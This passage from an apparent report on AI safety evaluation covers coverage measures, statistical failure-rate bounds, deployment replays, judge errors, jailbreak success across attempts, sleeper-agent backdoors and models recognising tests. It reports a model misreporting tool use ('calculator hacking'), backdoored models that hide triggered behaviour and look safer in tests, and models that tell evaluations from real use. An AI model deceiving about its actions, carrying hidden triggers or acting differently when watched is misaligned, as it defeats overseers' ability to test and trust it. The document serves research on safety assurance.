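| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
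|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Paraphrases | 1.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron measures most, so a developer could improve its score by adding requests for recipes to a safety test. RACC largely avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues also used RACC and the neuron measures to select prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless. Selecting half of the pool with RACC captured 70% of the useful prompts on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench. Selecting with the neuron measures captured 25% and 38%, worse than choosing at random.

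The evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is weaker. A later check compared different settings on one of the models, Vicuna. At the default settings, jailbreaks added less coverage than ordinary harmful prompts on five of the six measures on both benchmarks. These tables contradict the paper's text, which says that jailbreaks consistently added more.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to choose the calibration prompts. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from only two categories of harm and then measured the coverage of 100-prompt test sets. Compared with tests from the same two categories, the average RACC score was 10% lower when the tests shared only one category with the calibration set, and 25% lower when they shared neither. Wei and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a team gets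 less credit for testing harms that the calibration set leaves out.

RACC therefore has the same weakness as a written list of harms. If nobody thought to include conversations that encourage a user's delusions, the developer could reach 100% coverage without testing any, and adding some might barely change the score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that if the benchmarks fail to represent a category of harm, the coverage figures won't reflect it either. Ten calibration prompts proved too few, and a larger set helps with detail, but more prompts about known harms won't reveal an unknown one.

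The directions may also reflect a prompt's subject more than its danger, because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts and the method looks for differences between them. Wei and colleagues found that the prompt that added most to pair coverage was a question about how to protect user data from hackers, which a model should have no reason to refuse. It scored above the threshold on 24 directions at once, which covers 276 pairs.

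### Letting the model supply the list

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to list concepts without starting from known harms. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, trained on a model's hidden states from a wide range of text. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and learns to approximate each hidden state by adding together only a few of them. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has about a million features, of which about 107 are active on a typical token. Because so few are active at once, many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as watermelons or harmful requests. Researchers usually have another language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it.

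Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features to find out what benchmarks leave untested. For each question, they average a feature's activation over the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. They add up these averages over the whole benchmark and divide the total by the mean total across all features. A score of 1 means the benchmark covers the concept as much as it covers the average concept, and a score near 0 means the concept is missing.

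Bohacek and colleagues also score the model on each concept by averaging its marks, giving more weight to questions on which the concept's feature is more active. If a feature's activation is 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right, the model scores 0.1 for that concept. A low score shows where to look for a weakness, but it doesn't prove that the concept caused the mistakes, because the concept may appear in questions that are hard for other reasons. They report that the method rediscovered weaknesses documented in earlier research, such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

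They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. A few concepts dominated, including English football and the start of a new conversation. The benchmarks barely covered many concepts about the assistant itself, such as keeping professional boundaries in role play. They missed 314 concepts entirely, about 1% of the dictionary, including some about the law. People could read a list of that length in an afternoon and decide which gaps to write new tests for.

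The same result would be misleading as a coverage figure, though. The ten benchmarks reached about 99% of the concepts, but none of them is designed to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A school exam question can activate a chemistry feature, and so cover the concept, without testing how the model would answer someone trying to make a poison.

### Whether the concepts could make a complete list

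A coverage argument needs a list that includes every relevant kind of input. A dictionary of features is finite and comes from the model itself, and a computer can check which features each test activates. But the dictionary may be incomplete, because it depends on the text used to train it and doesn't reconstruct the hidden states perfectly. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method can find gaps only in concepts that the autoencoder represents. If the model uses a concept that has no feature, no test can show that the concept is missing from the list.

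The features on the list may also be unreliable, because a feature can activate only on texts about harmful requests and still fail to activate on many other such texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it.

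Most of the 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret responded to more than half of the similar texts, but 82 did not, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures. Human judges who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

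Suppose a feature labelled "questions about poisons" activates on only a fifth of such questions. Testers run 50 prompts that activate it, the model handles them all safely, and the testers mark the concept as covered. The tests would still have missed the kinds of poison questions that don't activate the feature, which are the majority, even though the label seems to include them. A developer who used the feature to monitor real conversations would miss those questions too.

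A larger dictionary could include more concepts, but Tian and colleagues found that its features tend to be less reliable. On average, features in dictionaries of 65,000 responded to 92% to 94% of similar texts, compared with 85% to 87% in dictionaries of a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, so a feature for mathematics does not activate when a feature for algebra does. The figures for whole dictionaries might be worse, because the study excluded features that rarely appeared or that stopped responding when the text was shortened. These filters removed 79% of the features sampled from the largest dictionaries. Rare features may be especially important in a safety case, since some of the worst requests are also rare.

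Even with a complete list of reliable features, testing each feature would not test their combinations. A test about adult doses of a painkiller and a test about homework would cover the concepts of painkillers and children, but wouldn't show whether the model gives the right dose for a child. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 features, which form about a billion pairs. If each prompt activated 100 features, it would cover 4,950 pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 200,000 prompts, and covering every group of three would take at least 94 million. An automated system could run 200,000 prompts, but something would have to judge all the answers, and some pairs may never occur together in natural text.

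Two prompts can also activate the same features but need different answers. "Can I take this with alcohol?" may be a harmless question about one medicine and dangerous about another, and a dictionary with a single feature for medicines would put both questions in the same cell. Splitting that feature by medicine would help, but the developer would need to know in advance where to split, as with the isosceles triangles.

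## Sampling from expected use to bound a failure rate

A team can test a model on a random sample from its operational profile, the mix of requests the model receives in real use, without needing a list of inputs, neurons or concepts to cover. The result can put an upper bound on how often the model fails in that use, but it can't show that the model is safe on every input.

### The rule of three

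Suppose that a model fails in a share p of conversations, and a team tests it on n conversations chosen independently and at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a high failure rate is unlikely to pass a long series of tests, so a clean record is evidence that p is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

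(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 100. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If one of those tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million, and the team needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to support the original claim.

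The 95% means that if the model failed more often than the bound, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's failure rate is within the bound.

The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so three million tests are enough whether the model could receive a thousand different prompts or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. The argument also needs no uniformity assumption. Sampling therefore suits general-purpose models much better than any of the coverage measures. However, it bounds only the average failure rate. A model that fails once in a million conversations could still fail every time someone asks about one rare disease.

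A low failure rate can also produce many failures on a popular service. At a billion conversations a day, one failure in a million means 1,000 failures every day. That might be tolerable if the failures are wrong answers about refunds, but not if they are usable instructions for making a weapon.

| Claim at a billion conversations a day | Failure rate | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 failures a day | 1 in a million | 3 million |
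| Less than one failure a day | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Less than one failure a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |

To claim less than one failure in a given period, a team needs to test three times as many conversations as the service handles in that period and find no failures. A claim of less than one failure a year therefore requires three years' worth of conversations.

### Random tests and tests spread across cells

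It seems wasteful to choose tests at random when testers know something about the system. Hamlet and Taylor compared the two approaches using the probability of finding at least one failure. For n random tests it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the testers instead run n₁ tests in a cell with failure rate p₁, n₂ in a cell with failure rate p₂, and so on, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

Suppose 90% of a model's conversations are about homework and 10% are about medicine. The model never fails on homework but fails in 10% of medical conversations, so its overall failure rate is 1%. The chance of finding at least one failure is 63% with 100 tests drawn at random from this mix, and 99.5% with 50 tests on each topic.

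Suppose instead that all the failures are in homework, at a rate of 1.1%, so the overall rate is still 1%. Random testing again has a 63% chance of finding a failure, but an even split has only a 43% chance because it puts fewer tests on homework. Dividing the tests in proportion to real use, with 90 on homework and ten on medicine, gives a 63% chance here and a 65% chance in the first case. A proportional split always does at least as well as random sampling, but rarely much better.

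This helps to explain why Hamlet and Taylor found so little advantage in cells whose failure rates the testers couldn't guess. They cite an earlier result by Duran and Ntafos in which 32 random tests were as effective on average as one test in each of 25 cells. A team that doesn't have to define cells can easily use the effort it saves to run seven more random tests. They recommend "suspicion testing", which focuses on parts of a program that are likely to fail, such as those written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project.

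Tests chosen this way are good for finding failures, but they don't follow the operational profile, so passing them all doesn't give the 3/n bound. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million in each of 100 cells takes 300 million successful tests, compared with 3 million to show the same for the average rate.

### Systems that must almost never fail

Safety engineers reached the limits of this method long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running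 at once, they would wait 114 years.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In reliability growth modelling, engineers plot how the failure rate falls with each fix and extrapolate. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and doesn't have to wait for users to type. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer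 than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the same limit in terms of what an observer should expect next. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. The formula also applies to conversations, so after a million test conversations without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next million. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would get through a million in under a minute and a half.

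Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics can't solve this, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time didn't let assessors assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that had to achieve a lower failure rate needed separate protection. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to AI systems with their external guards.

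In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to automated cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. If the cars do cause deaths at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

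More common harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough for a similar claim about injuries. Likewise, a chatbot developer can measure a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but may never collect enough evidence about the rare disasters that matter most.

### What prior confidence adds

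Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the car's driving record, although its engineers know much more about it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that an assessor updates with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks one for mathematical convenience may add assumptions that nobody can justify.

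Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present a version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* in which the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim, so confidence is at least that high under any of the others.

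After a clean record, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above p, the rate the assessor wants to claim. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is one failure in a million and the goal is one in 100 million. The table shows how many failure-free tests give 95% confidence.

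| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |

Strong prior confidence can therefore cut the testing by three-quarters, while weak confidence requires more tests than the rule of three suggests. A single failure can erase the savings. The method also uses a lower limit on the failure rate, the best that any such system could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues illustrate with 10⁻¹⁵. With that limit and 90% prior confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 0.75 million tests to about 21 million. After a failure, the worst prior is one under which a system that meets its goal almost never fails, so the failure is strong evidence that this system doesn't meet it.

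The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and independent tests, and the choice of θ needs justification. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, could provide this justification because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The payment program in the online shop's returns system could justify high confidence in the same way. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a language model gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 100 million conversations. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

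### Forecasting failures that the tests did not find

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's "elicitation probability". Measuring it shows which prompts came close to causing a failure, even if every answer in an ordinary test was safe, and most other systems don't offer this information.

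Jones and colleagues try to predict the highest elicitation probabilities among a very large number of prompts from those in a small sample. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They convert it to a score,

ψ(n) = −ln(−ln Q(n))

and assume that for rare enough prompts the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) ≈ c + d × ln n

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reason to expect such a line under fairly general conditions. The method fits c and d to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends the line.

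Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, although no prompt in the sample had more than a 0.01% chance of causing a failure.

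To test the method, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results on larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The comparison method assumes that the scores of all the prompts follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, instead of fitting only the highest scores.

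| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were better in some settings. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

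Most of these results concern the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku write full answers and checked them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts extended at most a factor of 1,000 beyond the sample, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they couldn't check this. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Their method is therefore better suited to a warning than to a guarantee. A forecast that someone will probably get a harmful answer during the first week is a good reason to delay a release, even if it is off by a factor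 of ten. A forecast of one failure in a billion is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because the same error could mean ten failures in a billion.

### Replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a large sample of its operational profile in its records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, used such records in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model so the researchers could compare the predicted rates with the actual ones.

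The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. Across three releases, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For nine kinds of prohibited content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in seven.

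But a much simpler forecast predicted the actual rates about as well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their replay predictions with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The replay predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average by the measure the team had registered in advance. For example, the researchers predicted 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, when the previous model's rate was 56.0 and the actual rate was 63.4. The replays were most useful when rates changed. They were closer than the simple forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

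The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the live one. They suspect the main cause was generating the test replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users, which they have since corrected. They estimate that the worst error without those differences would have been a factor of about 2.5. Later forecasts may therefore be better, but a safety case has to use the error the method actually had.

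The team also ran an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on its list, and found none in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated that the audit would probably have caught any new kind that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming it detects anything that appears at least ten times. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 29,000 times a day.

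Williams and colleagues say their approach turns coverage into two problems, collecting enough conversations and noticing what goes wrong in them. Like Anthropic's Clio system, it picks up requests that a written list would leave out, but it still misses rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million. OpenAI itself recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks.

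Outside researchers can't usually see a company's records, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the predictions about which of two models would do better were right. An outside auditor could use this method to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but not to support a precise rate.

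### When the profile changes

All these methods assume that future conversations will resemble the sample. Suppose a model fails once in ten million ordinary conversations but once in 1,000 conversations about a new medicine. If the medicine comes up in one conversation in 10,000, the overall failure rate is about two in ten million. If a news story raises that share to one in 100, the failure rate rises about 50-fold, to about one in 100,000, although the model hasn't changed.

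Williams and colleagues found that rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A more capable model also attracts new uses absent from its predecessor's records, and attackers change their requests on purpose. Statistical checks can show that a sample matched past use on the measured attributes, but they can't show that use will stay the same.

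The sample may also leave out whole groups of users. OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, developers using its API, and conversations with attached files. Its rates describe the remaining ChatGPT users, so a bank that built an adviser on the same model couldn't use them in its own safety case.

### Tests that are not independent

The rule of three applies only to independent tests, and conversations are often near-copies of each other. Suppose 3 million test conversations come from 30,000 accounts, each of which made the same kind of request 100 times. If the model handles either all of an account's requests well or all of them badly, the team has only 30,000 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the one in a million it would be if all the conversations were independent.

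*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the one before it failed. For a language model, a team could reduce the correlation by sampling one conversation per account, but that gives heavy users less weight than they have in real use. It also doesn't help when thousands of accounts copy the same prompt from a website.

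### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Nobody can read 3 million conversations, so another model usually decides which replies are failures. Let p be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the judge misses and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The share of replies it flags is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the model fails once in a million conversations, and the judge is very good, missing only 10% of failures and wrongly flagging only one good reply in 1,000. In 10 million conversations, the judge would flag nine of the ten real failures, along with about 10,000 good replies. A team that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of about one in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high.

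The team could try to subtract the expected false alarms, but the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 100 from one sample to the next. That is ten times the number of real failures, so the team couldn't distinguish this model from one that never fails. The team would also have to know the false alarm rate very precisely, because the judge would flag another 100 good replies if the rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%.

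People can solve this part of the problem by reading the 10,000 flagged replies. They would find the nine real failures but not the one the judge missed. If the judge misses a share m of failures, a clean record of n tests gives an upper bound of about 3/(n(1 − m)), not 3/n. Missing 10% of failures changes the bound little, but missing 90% makes it ten times as high. If the judge can't recognize some kind of failure, perhaps because it makes the same factual errors as the model, no number of tests can bound the rate of that kind.

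Measuring m is difficult because it requires a collection of real failures, which the team lacks. Testers can write artificial failures, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Checking the replies that passed is also impractical, because in this example reviewers would have to read about 10 million of them to find one missed failure.

The same graders produced both the rates OpenAI predicted and the rates it later measured, so the close match between them doesn't show that either is correct. If the graders missed half of all deceptive replies before and after the release, the forecast would still look accurate. Williams and colleagues used graders that the company had already validated, but they note that detecting deception often depends on signs of it in the model's written reasoning, and that those signs may not continue to appear.

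Outputs are easier to judge when they can be checked mechanically. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a program that encodes and then decodes a message, so its output should match its input. A developer can also run code that a model has written, or compare the shop assistant's statements about an order with the shop's records. A claim of a very low failure rate is much more believable for tasks like these than for advice or conversation.

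### When the model changes

Test results apply to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version, and calls for some new road testing of every version. Even a repair can undermine earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, so engineers need strong evidence that a repair hasn't introduced a new fault.

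Language models change often. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a clean record for GPT-5 would have been no protection against it. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to let some confidence carry over from an old version to a new one, but the assessor has to justify beliefs about how the two failure rates are related. Such beliefs are hard to defend because retraining can change a language model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the intended repair. A developer that finds a failure on its two-millionth test and retrains the model to remove it may therefore have to restart its count from zero.

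## Attackers, hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

Testing a model on a random sample of past conversations can give an upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use, but attackers search for prompts that make it fail. Once they find one, they can send it repeatedly or publish it for others to copy.

Suppose a model fails in a share p of ordinary conversations, and each prompt's share of attackers' messages is at most R times its share of ordinary users' messages. The failure rate among attackers is then at most R × p. After 3 million tests without a failure, the upper bound on p is one in a million. If R is 1,000, the bound for attackers is one in 1,000. If R is a million or more, there is no useful bound. R is infinite if attackers send a prompt that no ordinary user would write.

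Attackers exploit failures of the coverage argument's uniformity assumption. If one prompt in a million in a cell causes a failure, a handful of tests there will almost certainly pass, but an attacker needs only that one prompt. The second search in the Rainbow Teaming experiments found such prompts in many cells that had looked safe. An attacker can also break the fourth condition, that deployment stays within the list, by inventing a kind of prompt that isn't on it.

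### How success grows with attempts

Testing each attack once can be misleading, because attackers can try again. Suppose a team sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, once each, and it complies with ten. This result could arise in two ways. Every request might have a 1% chance of working each time, in which case an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed at least once with about 63% of them. Or ten requests might always work and the rest never do, in which case an attacker who tries each one 100 times will still succeed with only 1%.

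Real models probably fall in between, with some requests much easier than others, so success keeps rising but more and more slowly. Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that success follows a power law, a curve that testers can extend to larger numbers of attempts, but grows faster when the number of attempts is very large. The paper disputes both findings and suggests that the faster growth comes from the limited size of the datasets. The shape matters to a developer who has measured 100 attempts and wants to make a claim about 10,000.

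OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attack success by number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. Averaged across scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6 Astra's rate would be about 0.6% for one attempt and 45% for 100. The true figure for 100 is probably lower because scenarios differ in difficulty, but a safety case based only on the single-attempt rate would omit most of the risk from a persistent attacker.

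The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can affect the results even more than the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a keyword check, but 2.7% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. The researchers also sent unaltered harmful requests 100 times each, and half of the requests got at least one answer that the language model judge scored as harmful. They recommend reporting cumulative failures over repeated attempts, with a stated definition of success and a validated judge.

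A developer can claim from such results that particular attackers, with a stated number of attempts, succeeded at a certain rate. Testing attackers whose methods played no part in training broadens the claim somewhat. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, generating half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. But the result still doesn't put an upper limit on how often someone with a new approach would succeed.

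### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. A coding assistant might, for example, write safe code unless the request includes one specific five-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, and a tester trying a billion a second would need about 300 million years to try them all. Two requests for the same program, one with the phrase and one without, would fall in the same cell of any plausible list, so the trigger breaks the uniformity assumption. Sampling ordinary use doesn't help, because ordinary users almost never type the phrase. The true average failure rate could be below one in a billion even though anyone who knows the phrase gets unsafe code every time.

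*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called "sleeper agents", to behave normally until a trigger appeared. They then applied standard safety training, but the hidden behaviour survived, even when the training included adversarial examples meant to expose it. In some cases, the adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the behaviour remained. The researchers planted the triggers on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

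Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test, unlike the triggers above, which better tests might have found. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors are possible. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

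They give two kinds of construction, which differ in what the bank is able to inspect.

| | The bank can only run the model | The bank can also see the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Any classifier | Classifiers from two simple training methods |
| Assumption | Digital signatures are secure | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in graphs are hard to solve |
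| Result | The bank cannot find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | The bank cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

The first construction relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. To find such an input without the key, the bank would have to forge a signature. The bank could therefore cover every cell of any list short enough to test, and the clean and backdoored models would give identical answers on every test. If the bank could read the model's code, it might notice the signature check.

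In the second construction, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. If the mathematical problems behind the construction are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even in a full inspection. Someone who found a fast way to solve those problems could detect it.

These proofs assume a dishonest trainer, and they concern classifiers, not language models. The results for a bank that can see the weights cover only two methods for training models much simpler than a modern transformer. But the proofs rule out the general claim that enough testing or inspection will always reveal a backdoor. A safety case that relies on a model having no backdoor therefore also needs evidence about who trained the model and how.

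Goldwasser and colleagues also consider removing a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company ran the training correctly. This works when the company provides only computing power, but not when the bank also depends on the company's expertise. The bank could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive that. Or it could add random noise to each application, which can disrupt the trigger if the bank knows how large a change the trigger makes. It isn't clear how much noise would be harmless for text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

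### Telling a test from real use

The model may also respond to the fact that it is being tested, which breaks the fourth condition. The engineers' list may describe test prompts and real prompts identically, but the model treats them as two different domains, and the tests come from only one. Splitting every cell into "test" and "real use" wouldn't help, because no test could ever fall in the "real use" half.

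Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure systematically how well models recognise tests, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents performing tasks.

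Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. They chose a separate set of questions for each model because the best questions for one could be nearly useless for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

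Li and colleagues also found a bias in such measurements. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini, and the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The gap remained when they replaced the last few messages, so a replayed conversation may still contain signs of the model that wrote the rest.

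Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, assuming that it answers honestly. Developers and outside testers also check whether models recognise safety tests unprompted. One way is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. OpenAI did this after replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo Research did it in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Another way is to examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from this second method, taken from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

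| Model | Setting | Evidence | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's environments | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
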